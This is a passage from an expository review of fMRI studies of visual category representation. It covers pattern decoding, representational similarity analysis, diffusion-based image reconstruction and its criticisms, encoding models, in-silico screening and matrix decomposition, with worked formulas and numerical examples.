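The results for the face-preferring voxels are compatible with this reply. Faces could be identified from activity in those voxels in 94% of comparisons, but shoes in only 70%, which was not reliably above chance. In 2002 Mona Spiridon and Nancy Kanwisher reported further pattern analyses that they interpreted as support for specialised face processing.

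Cowell and Cottrell, in *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, showed how hard it is to choose between the two accounts with this kind of data. They trained a network on six categories of pictures from an earlier functional MRI study and analysed the patterns in its object-encoding layer as if they were brain responses. The same network reproduced both the results that Haxby and colleagues had taken as evidence for a distributed code and those that Spiridon and Kanwisher had taken as evidence for specialisation. Neither set of results can therefore show which kind of system produced it.

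The two accounts can also both be partly right. Haxby and colleagues grant that specialised regions could coexist with a distributed code. They also acknowledge that their view makes it puzzling that some people lose the ability to recognise faces after brain damage but still recognise other objects fairly well, since it holds that every part of ventral temporal cortex carries information about many categories. The experiment establishes that information about a category is present well outside the regions that respond most strongly to it, but not that the brain uses the information there.

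### Comparing every picture with every other

The same correlations can describe how a region arranges a whole set of pictures. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) starts by measuring how different the response patterns are for every pair of images. For images i and j, with patterns pᵢ and pⱼ, the usual measure is

dᵢⱼ = 1 − r(pᵢ, pⱼ)

The result is 0 for patterns that rise and fall together across the voxels, 1 for unrelated patterns and 2 for opposite ones. Suppose the two face patterns above came from photographs of two different people, and a cat produces the pattern (4, 3, 2). The values form a small matrix:

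| | Face 1 | Face 2 | Cat | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 1.98 |
| Face 2 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.35 | 2.00 |
| Cat | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0 | 1.65 |
| House | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.65 | 0 |

In these three voxels, the cat is much closer to the faces than to the house. The matrix is symmetric, so four pictures give six separate values, and n pictures give n(n − 1)/2.

To compare two systems, researchers show both the same pictures, compute a matrix for each system and correlate the values in the two matrices. They do not need to match voxels between brains or even use the same kind of recording, so RSA is useful for comparing people with monkeys, or brains with networks.

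Researchers can also compare a brain's matrix with one predicted from a hypothesis. If the region separates living from non-living things, the three pairs among the faces and the cat should have a value of 0, and the three pairs that include the house should be 1. These predictions correlate with the matrix above at about 0.98. But faces and cats are also curved, while houses have straight edges, so a hypothesis about curvature would predict the same matrix. RSA, like a contrast, has difficulty separating a category from the features that accompany it.

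### Forty-eight mammals

Telling a cat from a house requires only a coarse distinction. Haxby and colleagues combined the responses to 12 different examples of each category, so their experiment did not test whether patterns distinguish one cat from another, or a cat from a similar animal.

Badwal, Bergmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Scope and Limits of Fine-Grained Image and Category Information*, noted two problems with most earlier attempts to decode individual kinds of object. Some mixed fine distinctions with coarse ones, so a decoder could do well by separating animals from tools. Others used a single picture of each object, so a decoder could do well by recognising the picture. To avoid both problems, the team showed people 48 land mammals, with two pictures of each, over several scanning sessions.

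If a brain area encodes the kind of animal, two pictures of the same animal should evoke similar responses there, even when the pose and background change. When Badwal and colleagues compared repeated responses to the same picture, the patterns were highly reliable in both early and higher visual areas. When they compared responses to two different pictures of the same animal, only small effects remained in the lateral occipital complex. Early visual cortex also showed some similarity between the two pictures, but low-level visual appearance explained most of it. The lateral occipital complex seemed to carry some further information about the animal itself.

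Earlier studies that seemed to decode which object a person saw may therefore have largely decoded which photograph they saw. The effect could be small partly because of the method, since each voxel averages over so many neurons that distinctions between similar animals may cancel out. Finer distinctions may also be clearer further along the pathway. *Activity in perirhinal and entorhinal cortex predicts perceived visual similarities* (Ferko, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2022) found that activity in these two areas, which are next to the hippocampus, predicted most precisely how alike members of a category look to people.

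### Patterns in other people's brains

Haxby and colleagues compared patterns only within each person, because they had no good way to line up fine patterns across differently shaped brains. Shinkareva, Mason and colleagues (2008), in *Using fMRI Brain Activation to Identify Cognitive States*, trained decoders on some people and tested them on others. Twelve participants viewed line drawings of five tools and five dwellings, such as a hammer and a castle, six times each. Decoders trained on a participant's own data distinguished tools from dwellings with 87% accuracy on average. Decoders trained only on the other eleven people still identified the category reliably in ten of the twelve participants, and the individual object in eight.

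These results are hard to interpret as purely visual because participants thought about each object's properties whenever its drawing appeared. They had chosen these properties in advance, such as "cold", "knights" and "stone" for the castle. The informative voxels lay across much of the cortex, including areas involved in using tools. Some of the similarity between people's activity patterns may have come from thinking about objects such as hammers in similar ways.

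More recent results suggest that the details of the patterns are largely specific to each person. In the conference presentation *Shared visual categories, individual neural representations*, Colón and Rogers (2026) reported scanning people twice, several weeks apart, as they viewed familiar faces, places and objects. A decoder trained on a person's first session classified pictures in that person's second session with 65.5% accuracy, where chance was 33%. Decoders trained on other people reached only 42.2%. Decoding also stayed above chance outside the usual category-selective regions, which agrees with Haxby's main finding.

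Colón and Rogers matched voxels between people by position alone, so a small shift in a pattern's location could have made their decoder less accurate. *Many Brains, One Geometry* (Khajehnejad, Tronti and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible decoder, BRAID-fMRI, trained on eight datasets with 430,007 responses from 77 people. It divides each brain into 379 regions, converts each region's activity into a fixed-length list of numbers, and combines the lists to predict how CLIP would represent the picture. It then ranks candidate pictures by how closely their CLIP representations match the prediction.

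The candidates came from all seven datasets, and the decoder succeeded if it ranked the right one in its top ten. It did so for 21.7% of pictures from the Natural Scenes Dataset, 8.7% from THINGS and 0.3% from the dataset with the lowest success rate, compared with 0.08% by chance. In eight people for whom the team could compare methods directly, the shared decoder averaged 35.0%, while two established kinds of decoder averaged 27.1% and 21.1%.

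Khajehnejad and colleagues also left each dataset, with all its participants, out of training in turn and tested the decoder on it without adjustment. Accuracy improved as they added other datasets to the training, by between 10.9% and 92.1% of its starting value. They could not separate the benefit of more varied data from that of more data.

The researchers point out that scores in the combined collection could also be above chance because the decoder can tell which dataset a scan came from, which would let it rule out most of the candidates without knowing anything about the picture. They therefore also ranked pictures only against others from the same dataset. Training also pushed every brain's data towards the same CLIP representation, so the common arrangement in the output is partly a result of that choice and does not show that the brains themselves arrange pictures as CLIP does.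 The stronger evidence for shared information is the transfer to people outside the training data, together with the older result from Shinkareva and colleagues. The broad regions that carry information about a category seem to be more similar across people than the fine patterns within those regions.

### From brain activity to pictures

A decoder that chooses between categories or candidate pictures can only return one of the options it was given. Reconstruction aims to produce the picture itself. Recent systems first translate brain activity into a description that an image generator can use, and the generator then produces a picture from it.

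Most use a diffusion model, the kind of program behind many text-to-image tools. During training, a computer adds noise to a vast number of photographs and adjusts the network until it can remove the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts with random noise and removes a little at a time, guiding each step towards a description such as "a cat on a sofa". The model's prior is what it has learned about how photographs usually look, and it fills in details the description leaves out, such as the cat's whiskers.

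Scotti, Tripathy and colleagues (2024), in *MindEye2*, applied this approach to the Natural Scenes Dataset. Their system works in five steps:

1. A linear regression turns the person's 13,000 to 18,000 voxels into 4,096 numbers. Each person has separate weights for this step, and everyone shares the rest of the system.
2. A network turns those numbers into a prediction of CLIP's representation of the picture, which contains 1,664 numbers for each of 256 image tiles.
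3. A version of the diffusion model Stable Diffusion XL, which the team had retrained to accept CLIP image representations in place of text, draws a first picture. It is often distorted.
4. A captioning program writes a sentence from the predicted representation, and the ordinary version of Stable Diffusion XL redraws the picture with the sentence as a guide.
5. The system blends in a blurry image that it has predicted separately from the brain activity, which helps to restore colours and positions.

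The shared steps greatly reduce the scanning a new person needs. After training on seven people, the system needed only one hour of data from an eighth to perform about as well as a system trained on 40 hours of data from one person.

The scores suggest that some of the detail comes from the generator. The final pictures had an average pixel-by-pixel correlation of 0.32 with the originals, lower than the 0.40 for the blurry images alone, but they were far more recognisable. On a measure that uses a late layer of AlexNet, an early object-recognition network, they scored 98.6%, compared with 65.1% for the blurry images. The redrawing in step 4 cannot add new information about what the person saw, because the caption comes from the same prediction as the first picture.

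Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues (2025) say that current methods often produce unfaithful reconstructions, and they designed *Brain-IT* to make them more faithful. It groups voxels that behave alike into clusters shared by all participants, so that data from one person can help to interpret another's. They describe one branch that builds a coarse image from the features of VGG, an object-recognition network. Another branch predicts CLIP features, which guide a diffusion model that starts from the coarse image. The layout should therefore depend more on the recordings and less on the generator.

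### From brain activity to captions

Some systems produce words. MindEye2 generates a caption as a step toward reconstructing a picture, by passing its predicted representation to an existing captioning program. In 2025, Tomoyasu Horikawa published a different method called "mind captioning". People watched short silent videos in the scanner, and Horikawa trained linear decoders to predict, from their brain activity, the numbers that a language model produced for written descriptions of the videos. To describe a new video, the method starts without any meaningful words and repeatedly tries replacements, keeping those that bring the sentence's numbers closer to the ones decoded from the brain. It still produced informative sentences when Horikawa left out activity from the brain's language regions, so it does not depend on people silently describing the videos to themselves.

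*Brain-IT-VQA* (Beliy, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2026) extends Brain-IT to answer questions about a picture. It predicts units of language from brain activity and passes them to a language model, and it substantially outperforms earlier systems at both captioning and question answering.

Captions have one advantage over pictures as evidence about categories, because a caption has to name what was there. But a language model writes fluent, plausible sentences whatever its input, just as a diffusion model produces plausible photographs.

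### How much of the picture comes from the brain

In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) tested two earlier diffusion-based systems, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser, which had produced impressive pictures from the Natural Scenes Dataset. They ran both on a second dataset, Deeprecon, in which the training and test pictures come from separate categories. The output still looked realistic but was much less accurate. When people had viewed simple geometric shapes, the systems produced realistic pictures that looked little like the shapes.

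iCNN, an older method without a text-guided generator, worked on both datasets. *Deep image reconstruction from human brain activity* reports that although iCNN was trained only on natural photographs, human judges matched its reconstructions to the right original 91.0% of the time for artificial shapes and 99.6% of the time for letters. The failure on shapes therefore cannot be due only to a lack of information in the brain recordings.

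Shirakawa and colleagues then shuffled each voxel's responses to the test pictures separately, so that the resulting patterns no longer corresponded to any picture. They generated five images from each pattern and kept the one most similar to the test picture, which is how the StableDiffusionReconstruction team had chosen its published examples. Some of the selected images were convincing. Brain-Diffuser's developers had not selected images this way, and MindEye2 keeps the first image it generates, so this criticism of selection does not apply to every system.

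The other main problem, which applies more widely, is the similarity between training and test pictures in the Natural Scenes Dataset. When the researchers mapped the pictures' CLIP text features, they found about 40 clusters, most of which a single word such as "giraffe", "airplane" or "tennis" could describe. Training and test pictures fell into the same clusters, and many test pictures had close matches in the training set, even in their layout. A system could therefore do well by identifying a picture's cluster and letting the generator draw a typical example.

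To test this, Shirakawa and colleagues removed one cluster of pictures at a time from the training data, such as all the skiing pictures, and checked whether the predicted features for a skiing picture were closest to the skiing cluster. Accuracy dropped sharply for every cluster and was often 0%. In another test, the predicted CLIP features had to match the correct picture better than any of 8,859 training pictures, and they almost never did.

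Part of the reason lies in the mathematics of linear regression. Let each row of X be the brain activity for one training picture, and each row of Y that picture's features. Ridge regression, which discourages large weights, gives the weights W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, where λ sets the strength of the discouragement. For new brain activity x, the predicted features are

ŷ = Wᵀx = Σᵢ mᵢyᵢ, with m = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x

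Each yᵢ is the feature list of one training picture, so every prediction is a weighted mixture of the training pictures' features. If the training lists were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), every prediction would have the form (m₁, m₂, 0), and the regression could not predict (0, 0, 1) from any brain activity. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. In their simulations, training on more varied clusters allowed the regression to predict new clusters, so better data could reduce the problem.

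Even perfect decoding would not have made the pictures match the photographs. When the researchers gave the two systems a photograph's true features instead of features predicted from the brain, the output showed the right kind of scene but did not look like the photograph. Newer systems may do better. Scotti and colleagues report that MindEye2's generator produces pictures nearly identical to the originals from the true features.

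*BrainBits* (2024) reached a similar conclusion by limiting how much information from the recordings could reach the generator. Reconstruction methods used relatively little of the brain signal, and much of the detail came from the generator's prior. Pictures generated with no brain signal also scored far higher than most people would expect, so a reconstruction score means little unless researchers report that baseline too.

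Overlap between the test pictures and the diffusion model's own training data seems to matter less. *Improving visual image reconstruction from human brain activity using latent diffusion models* (2023), a follow-up from the StableDiffusionReconstruction team, reports that about 7% of the test pictures were in that training data and that excluding them did not change the conclusions. This answers the concern that the generator had memorised the test pictures, but not the concern that the brain decoder had trained on very similar ones.

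The choice of score can hide these problems. In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) measure the strength of a convincing picture as evidence by dividing the probability that it would look convincing if it carried information from the brain by the probability that it would look convincing if it carried none. With a good generator, those might be 0.95 and 0.90, a ratio of about 1.06, so realism is very weak evidence. If the test is instead whether the reconstruction can be matched to the original among 100 candidates, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.01, a ratio of 90. The numbers are illustrative, and the second ratio holds only if the candidates are hard to tell apart, because if the original is the only cat among them, knowing the category is enough to pick it out.

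Scoring a reconstructed image with the same features used to build it can also inflate the score. In a reanalysis that Kamitani and Shirakawa describe, images built from decoded CLIP features looked substantially different from the originals, yet they passed 75% of two-way comparisons scored with CLIP features. When the comparisons were scored with pixels, the result was close to chance. MindEye2's high CLIP score therefore deserves some caution, although its pixel correlations do not have this flaw.

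Kamitani's laboratory also developed iCNN, so the main critics of the newer systems have a competing method. But anyone can repeat their central tests, and *BrainBits* supports them with a different kind of analysis. The same concern applies to pictures that people only imagine, for which *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) recommends running the whole system on input without any relevant brain signal.

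A realistic reconstruction of a cat is good evidence that the brain recordings distinguish cat pictures from pictures of other familiar categories, and often that they contain some information about colour and layout. But the image generator may have added all of the fur, whiskers and expression, so these details are not evidence that visual cortex represents them.

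## Predicting brain responses from image features

An encoding model uses a description of a picture to predict how strongly each voxel will respond, whereas a decoder works in the opposite direction. *Image identification from brain activity using the population receptive field model* points out that a classifier can give only the answers it was trained on. An encoding model is more flexible because it can predict responses to any picture its features can describe, including pictures that nobody has viewed in a scanner.

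### Fitting and scoring a model

Take a single voxel. Each picture i has a list of features xᵢ₁, xᵢ₂ and so on, which might be the amount of vertical edge in one corner or how animal-like the object is. The predicted response is a weighted sum:

ŷᵢ = w₁xᵢ₁ + w₂xᵢ₂ + … + wₙxᵢₙ

The computer has to find the weights. If it simply picks those that best fit the recorded responses yᵢ, and there are many features and few pictures, the weights will fit the noise too. Ridge regression therefore penalises large weights. It minimises

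Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

and the solution, with one picture's features in each row of X and the voxel's responses in y, is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

With one feature, the formula reduces to w = Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + λ). Suppose a cat scores 1 for animal-likeness and a hammer −1, and the voxel's responses to them are 2 and −2. Then Σxᵢyᵢ is 4 and Σxᵢ² is 2, so the weight is 2 without a penalty and 1 if λ is 2. Researchers often choose λ by testing several values on held-back training data. They fit each voxel separately, so each has its own weights. Reconstruction systems use the same formula to predict features from brain activity.

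The fitted model then predicts responses to pictures it was not fitted on, and researchers usually score it by the correlation between predicted and measured responses. Even a perfect model would score below 1, because a voxel's response to the same picture varies from one showing to the next. Researchers measure this variation over repeated showings to estimate the noise ceiling, the highest score a model could be expected to reach. Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021), in *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, randomly split their scanning runs into two halves, correlated the responses from the two halves, and corrected for each half being noisier than the full data.

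If a model's predictions correlate at 0.4 with the measurements and the ceiling is 0.5, the model has reached 0.4 / 0.5 = 80% of the ceiling. Some researchers divide the share of variance explained instead, which is the square of the correlation in this example. The same model then scores 0.16 / 0.25 = 64%, so percentages from two studies are comparable only if both used the same measure. Scores are also unreliable for voxels with a very low ceiling, because at a ceiling of 0.1, an error of 0.05 in the correlation changes the score by 50 percentage points.

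### Picking out a photograph from edges alone

Kay, Naselaris and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying natural images from human brain activity*, used an encoding model to identify which photograph a person had seen. The two participants, both co-authors, viewed 1,750 greyscale photographs while the scanner recorded activity in V1, V2 and V3. The model's features came from Gabor filters, which measure how much striped contrast a picture contains at each position, angle and level of fineness, much as V1 neurons do.

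Each participant then viewed 120 new photographs. The model predicted a pattern of voxel responses for each photograph. For each measured pattern, the researchers picked the photograph whose predicted pattern correlated best with it. They identified 92% of the photographs correctly for one participant and 72% for the other, where guessing would give 0.8%. Those figures used responses averaged over 13 showings. With a single showing, accuracy was 51% and 32%.

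Increasing the number of candidate pictures reduced accuracy surprisingly little. With 1,000 candidates, it was still 82% in the better participant. Kay and colleagues also tested a model that described only where in the view each voxel responds. By extrapolation, they estimated that accuracy would fall to 10% with about 130,000 candidates for this location-only model and about 3 billion for the full model, so the angle and fineness of the edges carried a great deal of the information.

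None of these features describes a category. The model could pick out a photograph of a cat without any feature for cats, fur or animals, and when it picked the wrong photograph, that photograph tended to look similar to the right one.

### A map of meaning

Huth, Nishimoto and colleagues (2012), in *A Continuous Semantic Space*, used labels as features. Five men, three of them authors, watched two hours of film in the scanner. An observer labelled the objects and actions in each second of film with terms from WordNet, a database that links words by "is a" relations. The links supplied broader categories, so a clip of a wolf also counted as a clip of a canine, a carnivore and a mammal. This gave 1,705 categories. The predicted response to a wolf was the sum of the weights for "wolf" and every category above it. Another feature measured the total motion on screen. Without it, the weights for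 categories such as fire and snow could have reflected early visual cortex's response to movement.

Each voxel had 1,705 weights, too many to read on a map, so Huth and colleagues reduced them with principal components analysis, which finds the few directions along which the weights vary most. Four directions were consistent across most participants. Roughly, they separated things that move from things that don't, social things from everything else, civilisation from nature, and living from non-living things.

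When the researchers coloured the cortex by these directions, the colours changed gradually. The fusiform and occipital face areas lay inside a larger region for people, next to a region for animals, which gave way in turn to human action and outdoor spaces. Neighbouring voxels were more alike on these four directions than on any of 1,000 random sets of four, so reducing many weights to a few numbers could not by itself explain the smoothness. Huth and colleagues concluded that the familiar category-selective regions are peaks in broad gradients. A category without its own region, such as cats, still has a place on this map near related categories.

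The model behind the map predicted responses significantly in 22% of cortical voxels on average, but accounted for at least a fifth of the explainable variance in only 8%. Four directions are also too few to capture all the information in the model's weights. Using the full set of weights, the team could match 76% of film segments to the brain activity they had evoked, compared with 49% using the four directions. None of the four captured the real size of objects, although earlier experiments suggest that the brain represents it.

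Huth and colleagues also acknowledge that people and animals might lie close together because both have hair or because both move by themselves, and that it is hard to tell which from film clips. They suspect that occipital and inferior temporal voxels represent visual features and that parietal and frontal voxels represent concepts.

### Sixty-six object dimensions

Category labels don't capture how cats differ from one another, or whether a cat is more animal-like than a beetle. In *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, Contier, Baker and Hebart replaced labels with the 66 object dimensions that the THINGS team had derived from people's odd-one-out choices. Some dimensions are conceptual, such as "animal-related", and others are visual, such as "repetitive/spiky".

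People had originally judged only one picture of each object, so a green apple would have received the same redness value as the apple they judged. To give every picture its own values, the researchers used ridge regression to predict each dimension from CLIP's last layer, and applied it to the whole collection. They then fitted the encoding model to the scans of the three THINGS participants, leaving out one of the 12 sessions each time to test it.

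Predictions were best in lateral occipital and posterior ventral temporal cortex, but also significant in early visual cortex, the upper visual areas and parts of the frontal lobe. The weights reproduced much of the known map. "Head-related" and "body-part-related" mapped to the face and body regions, "house/furnishing-related" to the scene regions, and "food-related" to an area beside the fusiform gyrus. Among the new patterns, a dimension for bugs and other small non-mammals had its own map, without the responses in face and body regions that accompanied "animal-related". Most maps agreed well across the three participants and largely matched those from a separate dataset, but a few, including "hobby-related", did not replicate.

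If every region responds to a mixture of dimensions, why do some regions look so specialised? Contier and colleagues proposed that these regions respond to only a few dimensions, and measured this with a sparseness score. For a voxel with weights x₁ to xₙ, after setting negative weights to zero, it is

s = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √Σxᵢ²) / (√n − 1)

With four dimensions, the weights (3, 0, 0, 0) have a sparseness of (2 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 1, the weights (1, 1, 1, 1) have a sparseness of (2 − 2) / (2 − 1) = 0, and the weights (3, 1, 0, 0) have a sparseness of about 0.74. Face and body regions had the sparsest weights in all three participants. Scene regions varied more, and early visual cortex had a dense mixture of weights.

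On this account a face region differs from the cortex around it only in degree, which would reconcile Kanwisher's specialised modules with the distributed code that Haxby and colleagues described. However, the sparseness of face regions is partly built in, since the 66 dimensions happen to include one for heads. Sparse voxels elsewhere gave a stronger result. One cluster, in front of the right fusiform face area, matched pictures of animal faces best, although in two of the three participants it had shown no preference for human faces. Another, in orbitofrontal cortex above the eyes, matched sweet food. The animal-face cluster is an obvious place to look for a response to cats, and Contier and colleagues say it needs further study.

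### Dimensions against category labels

Contier and colleagues used the same dataset to compare a category model directly with a dimension model. The category model had 52 yes-or-no labels, for 50 broad categories such as "bird" and "vehicle" plus faces and body parts. For the dimension model, they picked the dimension that best indicated each category. Several categories shared a dimension, so this model had only 30 dimensions, and the category model had a deliberate advantage in number of predictors.

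They then divided the variance in the responses into the part that both models could explain and the parts that only one could. In the face, body and scene regions, 19% of the median voxel's variance was shared, another 10% was explained only by the dimensions, and 2% only by the labels. In V1 to V3, 4% was shared and the dimensions added 8%.

The dimensions clearly predict brain responses better than category labels do, but it's less clear that this is because the brain represents graded properties rather than categories. Two photographs of cats have the same label but different values on the dimensions, so the dimensions can also capture differences in colour, texture and pose. Their advantage in early visual cortex, where nobody expects categories, suggests that they do capture such differences. The values were also obtained using CLIP, which Contier and colleagues accept may have helped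 some dimensions more than others. A fairer comparison would use a category model with graded membership, in which a photograph of a tabby could be a better example of a cat than one of a hairless cat.

### Screening millions of pictures

A computer can run a fitted model on far more pictures than anyone could view in a scanner. In an early example, *Neural Encoding and Decoding with Deep Learning for Dynamic Natural Vision* (2016) used a "virtual-fMRI" experiment to predict every visual voxel's response to 15,000 photographs from 15 categories. One voxel's predicted responses were strongly selective for faces, and voxels across the known face regions had the same response profile.

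Ratan Murty and colleagues used screening to test whether category-selective regions respond most strongly to their preferred categories. If any picture without a face drives the fusiform face area more strongly than faces do, that is evidence against the area's selectivity for faces. Scanning had covered only a tiny fraction of possible pictures. Four people viewed each of 185 photographs at least 20 times. The researchers used activations from the network ResNet-50 to predict the average response of the face, body and scene areas.

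They compared the model with ten specialists in this part of the brain, who judged how strongly each region would respond to each picture, and with online participants, who rated how face-like, body-like or scene-like the pictures were. All the predictions concerned people whose scans the model had not used:

| Correlation with measured responses | Model | Specialists | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
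| All pictures | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Pictures within one category | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

Most of the model's success came from distinguishing categories, which the specialists could do nearly as well. But it also captured some of the differences between individual faces, which a verbal description such as "responds to faces" does little to predict.

The researchers then ran the model on about 3.5 million photographs. For each region, the 5,000 photographs with the highest predicted responses all belonged to the expected category. As a control, they repeated the procedure on units in AlexNet that had seemed selective for faces by the usual comparison. For these units, 85% of the top photographs were not faces, so the method can detect false claims of selectivity.

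Ratan Murty and colleagues would have scanned people viewing any counterexample, but they found none, so they did not scan anyone viewing the pictures the model ranked highest. The result therefore depends on how accurately a model fitted to 185 photographs predicts responses to millions of others. If the real face area responds strongly to some odd picture and the model underestimates that response, the search will miss it. The researchers expect poor predictions for line drawings and for faces implied only by context.

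One of their findings shows why measured responses still matter. They covered parts of each picture with thousands of random masks and found that eyes and noses contributed most to the face area's predicted response. Yet covering the eyes did not weaken the measured response in Tong's experiment. The nose might have been enough to keep the response strong in Tong's pictures, or the model might rely on eyes more than the brain does.

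Hwang, Adeli and colleagues (2025), in *In Silico Mapping of Visual Categorical Selectivity Across the Whole Brain*, looked for category selectivity beyond the known regions. As described in a short conference version, *Discovering visual categorical selectivity across the whole brain in silico*, they divided the cortex into 1,000 parcels and fitted a model to the Natural Scenes Dataset using features from DINOv2, a successor to DINO. For each parcel of interest, they searched ImageNet for the pictures with the highest predicted response and also generated new ones. For a parcel that overlapped a known face region, both the top pictures and the photographs that had evoked the strongest measured responses showed faces. A parcel outside visual cortex favoured hands using tools, such as pens and kitchen utensils, in all four participants examined.

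Hwang and colleagues present the new selectivities as hypotheses for future scans, having validated them only with further model predictions. That caution is warranted, because most regions chosen by predicted activation alone failed Golbari and colleagues' specificity test. A parcel whose top-ranked pictures show a hand holding a pen may respond to hands, to pens, or to fine movements near the body.

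### Generating pictures and recording the response

A photograph collection might not contain the picture that would activate a region most strongly, so researchers also generate pictures. The computer starts with an image, uses the encoding model to predict the region's response, and changes the image step by step to raise that prediction. Ratan Murty and colleagues used a generator that keeps the output looking like a photograph, and the results were recognisable faces, bodies and places. *NeuroVolve* (2025) generated images with the same aim for six regions, including V1 and the word area, and the results again matched the regions' known preferences.

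Testing predicted responses in new recordings is even more important for generated pictures than for photographs. The procedure that generates them searches for the highest predicted response, so it tends to select pictures whose responses the model overestimates. The generated pictures also differ from the photographs used to fit the model, so its prediction errors are likely to be larger.

Pouya Bashivan and colleagues carried out that check in monkeys in 2019. They used AlexNet features to predict the activity of neurons in V4, generated images from the fitted model, and showed the images to the animals while recording. In one test, they generated images to activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible, and these images activated neurons more strongly than hundreds of naturalistic pictures had. In the other, they tried to activate one neuron while keeping the other recorded neurons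 quiet. The generated images came closer to doing this than the naturalistic pictures, though they did not do it perfectly.

This is much stronger evidence than a good score on held-out photographs, because the model had to correctly predict responses to images unlike those it had learned from. However, it applies to neurons in V4 and doesn't confirm the pictures generated for the human face area or the tool-use parcel.

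### Different features, equally good predictions

An encoding model can pass such a test even if the brain does not compute the model's features. The simplest reason is that features occur together. In the earlier example, the cat scored 1 for animal-likeness and the hammer scored −1. If we add a feature for fur with the same two values, ridge regression with λ at 2 gives each feature a weight of 4 / (4 + 2) = 0.67, whether the voxel responds to animals, fur or both. Huth and colleagues give the example of a voxel that seems to respond to talking when it really responds to mouths. More varied pictures, such as hairless cats and fur coats, would help to separate the features.

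Variety cannot remove every ambiguity, because a weighted sum can be rewritten in other features:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = ½(w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂) + ½(w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂)

A model built on "fur plus roundness" and "fur minus roundness" can make the same predictions for every picture as one built on fur and roundness. Mixing Contier's 66 dimensions in a similar way could also produce a set that predicts just as well, so support for the named dimensions has to come from other evidence, such as the judgements that produced them and the sparse weights in some regions.

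In practice, very different features can identify the same regions. Contier and colleagues used human judgements, while *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026) used visual prototypes learned by its model, and the weights in both studies matched the known preferences of visual areas. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) reports that a single model, built on several layers of the network Inception V3, accurately predicted responses to film clips in both V1 and the fusiform face area. Those two areas surely do different things, but a large enough set of features can predict responses in both.

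*Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* trained networks directly on brain responses, leaving each region's preferred category out of the training pictures. For example, the model of a face region was trained without any pictures of faces. Most of the models still responded selectively to the missing category. The features that drive a face region may therefore be general ones that are more abundant in faces than in other things. The experiment shows that a model can predict a preference for faces without training on faces, but it did not test people deprived of faces.

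An encoding model also misses whatever its features leave out. The THINGS pictures exclude text, and Contier and colleagues found sparse tuning in face and body regions but little of it in word regions. Researchers can avoid choosing features in advance by splitting the brain activity itself into components and then checking which pictures evoke each one.

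## Splitting brain activity into components

Decomposition treats each brain response as a sum of a few recurring activity patterns, called components. Researchers don't have to choose features in advance, and the method can separate groups of neurons that share a voxel.

### Two ways to split a table

Arrange the responses in a table, with a row for each picture and a column for each voxel. A tiny invented example might look like this:

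| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Face | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Person eating pizza | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Two patterns, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), reproduce the whole table. The pizza row is twice the first pattern, the face row is the second, and the last row is their sum. Voxel 2 responds to everything at a similar strength, but the decomposition suggests that it may contain some neurons that respond to food and others that respond to faces.

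In general, the computer looks for two smaller tables whose product approximates the full one:

D ≈ RW

D holds the responses, each row of R gives the strength of every component for one picture, and each row of W gives one component's pattern across the voxels. In a real study, D has thousands of rows and columns, but about 20 components may be enough.

For any invertible matrix M, RW = (RM)(M⁻¹W), so mixtures of the components fit the table equally well, and a small error is not enough to identify the components. The same ambiguity allowed "fur plus roundness" to replace fur in an encoding model. To narrow the choice, each decomposition method adds its own condition. Principal components analysis makes the patterns perpendicular to one another and allows them to contain negative values, so they can cancel out. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in R or W,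 so components can only add up.

In *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks*, Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025) defend this non-negativity condition on the grounds that responses in the ventral visual pathway usually rise after a picture appears, and that a voxel cannot contain a negative amount of a neural population. They use a Bayesian version of NMF, which also assumes that most values in both tables are small. The non-negativity condition makes the method poor at detecting information that neurons carry by becoming less active.

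A sparse autoencoder, a tool that researchers also use to interpret language models, is a small network that rebuilds its own input. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, give a standard form. For one response x, a list with a number for each voxel, it amounts to:

z = max(0, Ax + b)

x̂ = Bz

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α Σⱼ zⱼ

The list z gives the strengths of the components, and each column of B is one component's pattern. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the component strengths, weighted by α. If one component with a strength of 3 rebuilds a response as well as four components with a strength of 1 each, training favours the single component because its penalty is 3α rather than 4α.

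Both methods keep the strengths non-negative. NMF usually compresses the data into far fewer components than there are voxels, while a sparse autoencoder can have several times as many components as voxels, because the penalty keeps most of them inactive for any one picture. The autoencoder can therefore include a component that is active for only a few pictures, such as those of people brushing their teeth. Unlike NMF, it also allows negative weights in its patterns.

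### An unexpected response to food

Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher (2022), in *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex*, applied Bayesian NMF to responses from the ventral visual pathway in the Natural Scenes Dataset. They analysed four participants, publicly registered their methods and hypotheses, and then repeated the analysis on the other four. Each person's data yielded about 20 components. To find shared components, they correlated the components' responses to pictures that everyone in the group had seen, and kept the components with a median correlation above 0.5.

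Of the five components that passed, four responded most to scenes, faces, text and bodies, respectively, so the method recovered the best-known selectivities without using labels or voxel locations. The fifth responded to food, including pizza, broccoli and bananas. The five components from the first group accounted for about half of the repeatable variance in the second group's reliable voxels.

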